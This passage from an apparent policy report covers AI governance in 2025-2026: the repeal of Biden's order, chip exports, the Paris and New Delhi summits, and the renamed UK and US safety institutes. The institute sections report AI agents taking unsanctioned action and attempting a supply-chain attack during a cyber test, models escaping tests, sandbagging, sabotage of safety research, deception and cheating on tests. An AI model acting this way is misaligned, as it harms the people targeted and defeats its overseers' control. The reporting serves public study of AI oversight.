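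One of the administration's early decisions on chips fits that view. In May 2025 the Commerce Department rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before he left office. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule would have capped chip sales to most of the world and kept a complete ban on sales to countries such as China and Russia. It would also have restricted exports of the weights of very large models, using a computing threshold like the one in Order 14110. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have "stifled American innovation". The department also tightened other chip controls, and an under secretary, Jeffery Kessler, promised to share the technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries, as one would expect in a race.

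In 2025 the US government tightened and then loosened its controls on selling AI chips to China. In April it required Nvidia to get a licence to sell China the H20, a chip that Nvidia had deliberately weakened to comply with earlier controls. In July officials said they would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip several times more powerful, with the government taking 25%.

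Officials had a competitive argument for this. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in July that selling Chinese developers enough chips would keep them dependent on American technology. On this view, if China can't buy from Nvidia, it spends the money at Huawei, which uses it to make better chips and may then take Nvidia's customers elsewhere. That is a respectable argument about the chip market, but a poor one for anybody worried about who builds the strongest AI first. Chinese developers can use the H200s immediately, and Huawei may improve anyway because the Chinese government badly wants its own chips.

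The definition treats "a country's firms" as a group, but their interests can conflict. Nvidia gains from selling chips to China, while those sales give OpenAI's and Anthropic's Chinese competitors more computing power. An official can put competitiveness first and still have to choose between these firms' interests. The government's share of the revenue doesn't fit the definition, because a levy on sales doesn't help any American firm lead. It looks more like ordinary fund-raising, and the reversals also came during trade negotiations with China. In 2025 officials usually justified AI policy by competitiveness, but money or a trade deal sometimes mattered more to them.

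The decisions also weaken a common argument against safety rules, that the United States must not lose even a few months to China. A government that believed this claim would hesitate to sell China what it needs to catch up. Officials did not settle on a consistent alternative either. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reported that in early 2026 the Commerce Department submitted a draft of new export rules for review and then withdrew it without explanation.

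### How much restraint the repeal removed

There is no public record of Order 14110 making a developer delay, change or drop any model. It gave officials information but no power to act on it, and only the one-off survey took effect. The Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded the order's thresholds, and that the threshold for models was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". Developers let the government test some models before release, but under voluntary agreements with the safety institute, and the repeal left those agreements in place.

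But the order would soon have mattered more. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released four weeks after the repeal, probably took well over 10²⁶ operations to train, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI. Other companies soon trained models of that size. Under the draft rule, each of them would have had to notify the government before training began and answer questions about safety afterwards. The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, thought the rule would give officials extremely broad and flexible powers to gather information. Voluntary agreements reach only the companies that sign them. The early ones covered OpenAI and Anthropic, so the government could end up knowing far less about other developers than about those two.

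Regular reports would have let the government learn that a dangerous model existed, which it would need to know before it could hold the model back. They might also have made some companies test more carefully, although there is no evidence that the 2024 survey did. For someone who thinks serious regulation was coming, the repeal is a substantial setback, because it removed the foundation for that regulation and perhaps several years of practice in using the reports.

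The government might never have built on that foundation. The next administration would have had to finalise the rule and defend it against Republicans in Congress who, as Robusto noted, already considered it a misuse of the Defense Production Act. Officials would probably have needed a new law to go from collecting reports to blocking releases, and Congress had shown little sign of passing one. The repeal therefore removed almost no existing restraint, though it also removed an unknown, probably modest, chance of restraint later.

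Trump left the Defense Production Act unchanged, so any president could order the reports again. When he returned to the dangers of frontier models in June 2026, he asked companies to share new models with the government before release but did not require it.

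## The Paris summit and the change of course in Europe

Ministers at the Seoul summit agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. That summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump repealed Biden's order. Its final statement does not mention thresholds, and the leaders talked mostly about investment and national ambition. During 2025, Britain and the European Union also dropped or delayed AI laws of their own.

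### A larger summit with a new agenda

France shared the chair with India and called the meeting the AI Action Summit. Ministers at Seoul were already using that name in May 2024, more than five months before Trump's election, so it was not a response to him. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the main themes as innovation and investment, culture, the environment, and access to AI for poorer countries. Britain had limited the Bletchley summit to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France brought in more than 1,000 from over 100. The larger attendance made it harder to agree on a common text but helped to attract investors.

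President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, followed with €200 billion for Europe as a whole. More than 60 companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of this, and the Commission would add the rest. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford welcomed the French money but could not tell how many years it would cover. He noted that the big American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion a year.

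The mood among the guests was cheerful. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told them the biggest risk "could be missing out". OpenAI executives told Axios that, in private meetings, government leaders cared more about getting data centres built in their countries than about safety.

Stanford HAI offered three reasons for the change. France wanted to prove that Europe could do more than regulate Californian companies. Supporters of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, had gained influence. And the Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, which drew more attention to international competition. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) concluded that attention had shifted almost entirely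 to competition. That fairly describes the speeches and investment announcements, but the text governments signed was mostly about inclusion and sustainability.

### The Paris statement beside the Bletchley declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its list of signatories. Neither the statement nor the Bletchley declaration is binding, so the difference between them is what governments were willing to sign.

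| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Nothing |
| Loss of control | "Issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Nothing |
| Misuse | Special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Risks to "information integrity" only |
| Developers' duties | "Particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing | No duty, but a note of earlier voluntary commitments |
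| Work for governments | Shared evidence on frontier risks, risk-based policies, a research network | A platform for public-interest AI, and observatories for energy use and jobs |
| Market power | Nothing | "Avoiding market concentration" as part of a priority |
| Next steps | More safety summits | UN talks on AI and a UN scientific panel |

The word "risks" appears once in the Paris statement and more than a dozen times in the Bletchley declaration. The Paris signatories called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on safety. They also gave more attention to work and energy than the governments at Bletchley did. But they didn't continue the earlier summits' work on catastrophic risk, even in general terms.

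The news site Transformer published a leaked draft of the summit statement, dated 30 January, the week before the summit, which left time to revise it. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's safety institute, described the draft as platitudes with nothing concrete on technical research or government testing. The final version was identical to the draft, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

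### Who signed, and why Britain and the United States did not

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, France and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 22 signed in Paris. Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines did not sign, but the absence of Britain and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, mattered far more.

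Britain gave two explanations for not signing. On the day, a spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters (Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill) that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The government then said that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions about national security. Safety researchers were making similar criticisms. But Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of the University of Oxford thought Britain was mainly aligning itself with Washington and already preferred lighter regulation than the EU's (*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*). The government's account and theirs could both be true. Bradley had argued before the summit that the new American administration had no interest in signing such a text, and that Britain should in that case consider refusing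 too.

The Americans gave no reason at first. CSIS reports that they disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral institutions and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The Times reported during the summit that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, which the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI, a British defence institute. If so, the hosts refused the last two demands, since the final text mentions both the environment and the UN. They may not have needed persuading to leave out existential risk, because Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had already dismissed such risks as "science fiction".

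### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance gave his first foreign address at the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. In his most quoted line, he said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety" (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised to keep American AI the world's "gold standard", avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and make sure it created jobs for American workers.

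Vance also argued that the loudest calls for regulation often come from companies that already dominate the market, so politicians should ask whom a safety rule helps. This is a reasonable worry, since a large company can afford lawyers and testers that a start-up can't. But Wildeford replied that big technology companies mostly lobby against regulation. The rules that safety researchers wanted also would not have applied to the start-ups and graduate students whom Vance said he was protecting. Biden's reporting thresholds, for instance, had covered very few companies.

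He was blunter with other governments, calling it a "terrible mistake" for them to tighten rules on American technology companies and saying that America "cannot and will not accept that". This undercut the hope that countries would restrain developers together, since the United States was now pressing others not to regulate its companies as well as declining to do so itself.

Near the end of his speech, Vance described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which he said are dangerous in the wrong hands and tools of liberty in the right ones. He added that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". He acknowledged the danger but still put the American lead first, as the administration did in its Action Plan five months later.

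### A safety report in a side room

The first International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, came out on 29 January 2025, in time for the summit. Yoshua Bengio led the work. According to *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated the 96 experts who worked on it. They took the UN's climate panel as their model and meant the report to inform the discussions in Paris.

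The French hosts left the report to a side event, and the leaders did not mention it in their statement, although France was one of the governments that had backed it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that organisations hastily arranged sessions on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city. Around 100 other events took place over ten days, and some included detailed discussions of loss of control.

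Companies did better on their Seoul promises than governments did. Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all published new safety commitments before the summit, and by Wildeford's count every leading company investing billions in AI was then covered by one. According to CSIS, none of them presented its framework at the summit. Mistral, the French company that Macron was promoting, had signed up at Seoul but published nothing, and few people at the summit seemed concerned.

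### The reaction of safety researchers

Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks, that their timescale required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity to do so. Before the summit began, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, had called the leaked draft's failure to address catastrophic risk "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

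Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, said the process begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined". His institute had urged countries not to sign. In Davies's *'Devoid of any meaning'*, he blamed the refusals on the weakness of the text. That fits Britain's explanation but not the American one, since a stronger statement on safety is unlikely to have won over Vance.

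Dario Amodei also called the summit a "missed opportunity", and headlines grouped him with the other critics. But his priorities in the full statement, which Anthropic published, differed from theirs, and a politician could accept much of it and still treat AI as a race. His first concern was that democracies stay ahead in AI and keep authoritarian countries from using it to gain military dominance, which meant paying more attention to the supply of chips. His second was security risks, where he asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and to help independent evaluators measure dangerous abilities. His third was the effect on jobs.

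Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that many of his colleagues, himself included, had "underestimated the speed and scale" of the political change. They had expected the hosts to respect the Bletchley process even if priorities shifted. He advised against trying to bring the next summit back to safety. He wanted a separate, narrower process on the security risks of the most advanced models, because it would need fewer rules across the economy and American officials might find it easier to accept. Wildeford was more relaxed, since the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022 and he expected it to change again in 2026.

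### Two other verdicts on Paris

Some commentators welcomed the change. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that the summit was a chance to marginalise the risk of extinction for good. He said politicians had adopted the vague term "AI safety" so that they could discuss real dangers while placating people who feared extinction. For him, the real dangers included disinformation, cyberattacks and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He wanted the government testing institutes to keep examining models for these, and he thought Britain and the United States should have signed the statement to confirm the change. Tasioulas and his colleagues also welcomed the move from existential threats towards human rights and the future of work.

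MacCarthy's argument is stronger as a criticism of some safety researchers than as a defence of the summit. The signatories mentioned only one of the dangers he considered real, the threat to information, and left out weapons and cyberattacks as well as extinction. Bengio's experts had also used evidence to try to determine which risks were real and which were speculative. Amodei pointed to his own company's research, which had found that models can deceive their users and pursue unintended goals if developers don't train them very carefully. These findings don't prove that anyone will lose control of a model, but they make "science fiction" a poor description of the worry.

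Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute and attended as delegates, criticised the summit for other reasons. They thought the hosts' aim of promoting AI in the public interest was losing out to a false sense of urgency about an arms race. In their view, the idea of a race concentrates power in a few technology companies and distracts from what AI is used for, such as surveillance and replacing workers. They wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI, and data centres to stay within environmental limits. They also saw the prominence of military AI in Paris as a sign that the race had taken over.

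Neither of them mentioned extinction, but they objected to the same race dynamics that worried many safety researchers. They disagreed with Amodei on this more than Bengio did. The two groups rarely worked together, and the hosts could disappoint both.

### Britain puts off its bill

Britain had begun to change course before the summit. On 13 January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and backed its 50 recommendations. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. He proposed a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030, special zones where developers could build data centres faster, and a new unit to maximise Britain's stake in frontier AI. He also recommended continued support for the safety institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute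 days after the Paris summit.

Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. The bill would have been the clearest case of a country moving from voluntary promises to law, as METR and others had hoped.

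The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, and they did not expect to introduce it for at least another year. They had still not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

This is better evidence of a change of priorities than anything said in Paris. Ministers had a manifesto promise and a large majority in Parliament, and Kyle himself said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that governments must avoid it "at all costs". They still judged that the disadvantages of regulating American companies before Washington did were too great.

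### The European Union drops one law and delays another

On 11 February, the second day of the summit, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive, proposed in 2022, was meant to help people harmed by AI win compensation. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about risky systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. Askell and her co-authors had counted liability among the things that keep companies careful, so the withdrawal was a loss for safety. But the EU had already agreed a new product liability law in 2024, which treats software as a product and gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law.

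Tasioulas and his colleagues saw American influence in the change. For years scholars had expected the EU's rules to spread to the United States, because companies that sell in Europe have to follow them anyway. Now a "Trump factor", including the threat of tariffs, seemed to be pulling the EU towards the American model. They noted that American businesses had criticised the liability directive. American pressure probably contributed, but European leaders were also worried about falling behind, as von der Leyen showed in her Paris speech when she said that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs".

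In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing parts of the AI Act. The Act's strict duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission wanted to delay them by up to sixteen months, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. It argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready. Any change needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

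This delay matters less than Britain's to someone worried about catastrophe, because it concerned everyday uses of AI and the Commission kept the original timetable for the Act's duties on makers of general-purpose models.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and opened it to the public, and about 300,000 people attended. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as more of a trade show than a policy conference. Indian ministers expected over $200 billion of investment within two years. Eighty-eight countries and international organisations initially endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, this time including both the United States and China (Nolan, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, 2026).

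The United States signed in New Delhi without showing a new interest in restraint. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the summit that the country "totally" rejected global governance of AI. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), the signatories promised only voluntary cooperation and made no concrete commitments on safety, although they called secure and trustworthy AI the foundation of public trust.

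Leading AI companies also promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI serves badly. Both promises are useful, but neither would hold back a dangerous model, which the Seoul promises were meant to do. Russell, who had been scathing about Paris, called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. But Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute said that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", and that none of this had reached the official outcome.

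Safety therefore stayed off the main agenda, as in Paris, though the focus had shifted somewhat. Macron and Vance had talked about winning, whereas many delegates in New Delhi worried more about depending on the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Bengio, who presented the second edition of his report there, shared that concern and said countries should prepare a "Plan B" if they could not trust their partners. This concern gives middle-sized countries a reason to cooperate, but their first aim was to get access to AI rather than to slow it down.

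The scientific work has continued through a UN panel on AI that the Paris signatories had backed. According to Mila, the panel, which Bengio co-chaired with the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

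## What the renamed safety institutes kept and lost

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. On 3 June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither body had ever had the power to block a model. Testers without that power can still look for dangers and report them, but a new remit might narrow what they look for or whom they may tell.

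### Three remits and four risks

A public body's remit is the set of subjects it works on. A safety remit covers serious harm from an AI system whatever the cause, including malicious users, careless developers and the system's own behaviour. A security remit covers harm done by adversaries who misuse, attack or steal a model. A standards remit covers methods, such as how many attempts to give a model before concluding that it can't do a task. Standards can help with almost any risk, but somebody else has to decide which risks are worth measuring.

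Safety and security overlap a good deal. For example, testers in both fields should want to know if a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A standards body can contribute a way of measuring "uplift", which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

A model escaping its operators' control is clearly a safety problem, but it counts as a security problem only if officials are willing to treat the model itself as the adversary, since there may be no human one. For anyone worried about catastrophic risk, a change from "safety" to "security" could do the most damage here.

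Biased decisions, such as a hiring tool marking down women, count as a safety problem only in the broadest sense, and they fall outside security because nobody is attacking anyone. By contrast, a security body can treat a foreign model that repeats its government's propaganda as foreign influence, though few people would call the model unsafe.

| Risk | Safety | Security | Standards | British remit from February 2025 | US remit from June 2025 |
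|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model helps make a bioweapon | Yes | Yes | Method only | Named | Named |
| Model escapes its operators' control | Yes | If the model counts as an adversary | Method only | Named ten days late | Not named |
| Biased decisions | In the broadest sense | No | Method only | Ruled out as a focus | Not named |
| Foreign model carries propaganda | Rarely | Yes | Hard to define | Not named | Named |

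### What the British minister changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless promised that its work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

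That was mostly true. The founding paper of 2023 included harms to society among the things to test, but the institute put its effort elsewhere. When it first described its tests in May 2024, they covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the ability to act without supervision, and how well companies' safeguards worked. Dropping bias brought the official description closer to what the staff already did. Kyle wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with discrimination, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

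The press release did not mention loss of control. Ten days later Kyle (2025) addressed it in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. Citing Yoshua Bengio's international report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them. He repeated this to Parliament the same day in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), adding that the institute would be "critical to this mission". He had also told it to test models from any country, which would include Chinese ones, though he did not mention propaganda.

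The minister wrote that loss of control remained within the institute's remit, but he mentioned it almost as an afterthought. The institute's later work is better evidence of whether he meant it.

### What the British institute did next

The institute, which still abbreviates its name to AISI, did more work on loss of control after the renaming than before. In August 2024 it had planned research on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) for models that might escape control. Less than a month after the renaming, AISI published its approach to technical solutions for misuse and loss of control. In spring 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests for whether a model can copy itself without help, and in October it released a software library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy models.

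In November 2025 the institute published misalignment tests of three of Anthropic's Claude models, including Opus 4.5, which was not yet on the market. Another study that winter compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. In April 2026 the institute reported on whether recent models would sabotage safety research when asked to help with it.

AISI also paid other people to work on the problem. The Alignment Project, a fund it runs with partners, had raised £27 million by February 2026, when it chose its first 60 research projects. An earlier scheme, opened in October 2024, offered grants of up to £200,000 for work on systemic safety, or how well society copes with AI.

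In 2026 AISI disclosed a real, if small-scale, loss of control. During one of its routine cyber tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident, tampering with software that other people rely on. It also built simulations to see whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would do the same, and found that it did so more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Cyber testing is the core of any security remit, and AISI studied these failures as failures of alignment. Its decision to publish an account of losing control of its own experiment suggests that it was not trying to play down the problem.

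The ordinary security work grew too. In spring 2026 AISI published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July 2026 it reported that the best models anyone can download were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

Some of AISI's research had little to do with security. Staff studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI persuades people, why models flatter their users, and how much AI speeds up office work. None of the titles on the institute's blog concerns discrimination, so it kept to that part of the announcement. Otherwise the new name seems to have limited the researchers very little. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, AISI still described itself as a body for "AI safety and security research" and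 said it had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

The institute's access to companies also widened. Anthropic signed a partnership with the government on the day of the renaming, Google DeepMind signed a broader research agreement with the institute in December 2025, and Microsoft followed in May 2026. This access remained voluntary because the government did not introduce the law Kyle had promised. Readers also cannot tell from a list of publications what the institute found but did not publish.

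The UK's AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024. By July 2026 it had more than three times the staff of its US counterpart, CAISI, and almost six times the funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The two ratios differ because Transformer also counted half of a two-year loan to CAISI. Both imply a budget of $80 million to $90 million for AISI.

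### What the US commerce secretary changed

U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the work in terms that broke more sharply with the past. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that the old standards would no longer limit innovators. The charge did not fit the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which had written only voluntary guidance and could not censor anyone.

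His department then gave CAISI six tasks:

- help industry write voluntary standards, and develop guidelines on the security of AI systems;
- make voluntary testing agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for national security risks;
- compare American AI with that of adversaries, and track who is adopting foreign systems;
- look for security flaws, hidden malicious behaviour and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems;
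- coordinate testing with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and ensure US dominance of international standards.

The testing tasks would have suited the old institute, but the last one would not, because it made a body that tests AI for danger also responsible for resisting other governments' rules on American AI. This made competitiveness part of the institute's official duties, in line with what Vance had told other governments in Paris.

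CAISI's national security tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not listed. The listed risks were only examples, so it could have been added, but it was hard to call "demonstrable" when in mid-2025 it existed mostly in laboratory experiments. The department did ask for checks on covert behaviour, but only in adversaries' systems, so nobody was explicitly responsible for American models that deceived their operators.

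Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group worried about AI risk, praised the announcement's attention to security flaws and to testing both American and foreign models. Its president, Brad Carson, said lawmakers still needed to give the centre enough resources and authority.

By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name followed Trump's usage. *What AI's rebrand to "super intelligence" means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that he prefers the term for AI of any kind and that federal agencies have adopted it, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Despite the new name, and a year in which AI agents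 had broken out of several tests, officials still did not mention loss of control.

### American testing after June 2025

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's national security work continued under the new name. In November 2024 the institute had set up a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to pool expertise on weapons, infrastructure and hacking. Its founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce kept growing after the renaming and by May 2026 included people from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The Biden administration had already described the taskforce's purpose in 2024 partly as maintaining American leadership in AI, so it needed little change.

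CAISI also reached more developers. The early testing agreements covered only OpenAI and Anthropic, but in May 2026 the centre announced new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, the Miami Herald reported. Axios noted in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that people had expected the centre to switch from safety to acceleration, but it had kept testing. Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website describing the new agreements, without explanation.

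CAISI's published tests were mostly of Chinese models. In late 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly published pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST lists CAISI's evaluations of specific developers' models, and all those since the renaming cover Chinese companies. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and again in April 2026, then two models from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). It also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI.

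CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what these evaluations contain. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, to be probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out in June 2026, and about as good as a leading American model from six months earlier. One test measured how far a model could get in turning each of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser into a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

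The testers also tried to misuse the model. It refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exercises that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. It was fairly hard to hijack with instructions hidden in an email or document.

This was careful, useful work, and it covered the bioweapon risk and part of the cyber risk well. But it only concerned what people could do with the model or to it. The testers did not examine whether GLM-5.2 would deceive or resist its operators, as AISI had done with Claude. They also had no section on propaganda, although CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek had measured how often the models repeated the Chinese government's narratives.

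### The June 2026 limits

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model tests while they carried out an executive order. The order, issued a week earlier, set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing internally. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some of their colleagues complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

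The Journal relied on unnamed sources, but others took its report seriously. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish again as far as possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help American developers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He wanted openness for competitiveness and the officials who imposed the limits wanted secrecy for security, but neither argument depended on the old safety mission.

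Later accounts differ on how complete the halt was. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST's pages show that this is too sweeping. CAISI (2026) released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, five weeks after the Journal's story, and its report on Z.ai's next model must have come after that model's release in mid-August. The centre has also published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is open for comments until February 2027.

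The limits therefore seem to have applied mainly to reports about American models. Publication of American results did not stop entirely, since the GLM-5.2 report included American models' scores for comparison. The centre had published no full evaluation of an American model for over a year before June 2026, so the instruction may have formalised what was already happening.

Keeping some results secret is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, and companies may share more with testers they trust to be discreet. But AISI published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the same months, so testers can tell the public roughly how dangerous a model is without helping criminals use it.

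The secrecy has since extended beyond CAISI. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them.

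### Whether the new names mattered

The claim that the renaming changed little is close to right for Britain. The institute stopped working on bias, which had been a very small part of its work, and kept everything else that safety researchers cared about. Its work on loss of control grew. That work might have grown faster under the old name, but the institute's record contains no evidence of this.

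The American case is worse, though most of the damage came in 2026, after the renaming. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House to answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. By November staff were reporting there informally.

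Critics told the Associated Press that politicians might now alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The second view has some merit, since closeness to power has not hurt AISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its director came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But British ministers have not removed a director in his first week or stopped the institute's reports, and such interference is a better test of independence than which building the staff work in.

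CAISI was never very independent. No law sets out its remit, so Lutnick could rewrite it in a press release, and a Democratic commerce secretary could have done the same. It also had little influence to lose. In June 2026, officials blocked access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days earlier, but according to Transformer, its results had little effect on the decision.

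Critics are partly right that the United States dropped loss of control. As of July 2026, Paul Christiano, an early advocate of responsible scaling policies, was still the centre's head of AI safety. The centre has published research on models that cheat in tests, and its advice on incidents during testing is also relevant to the problem. But it has not published an evaluation of whether any leading model might escape control, which was the most important thing a safety institute could have told the public.

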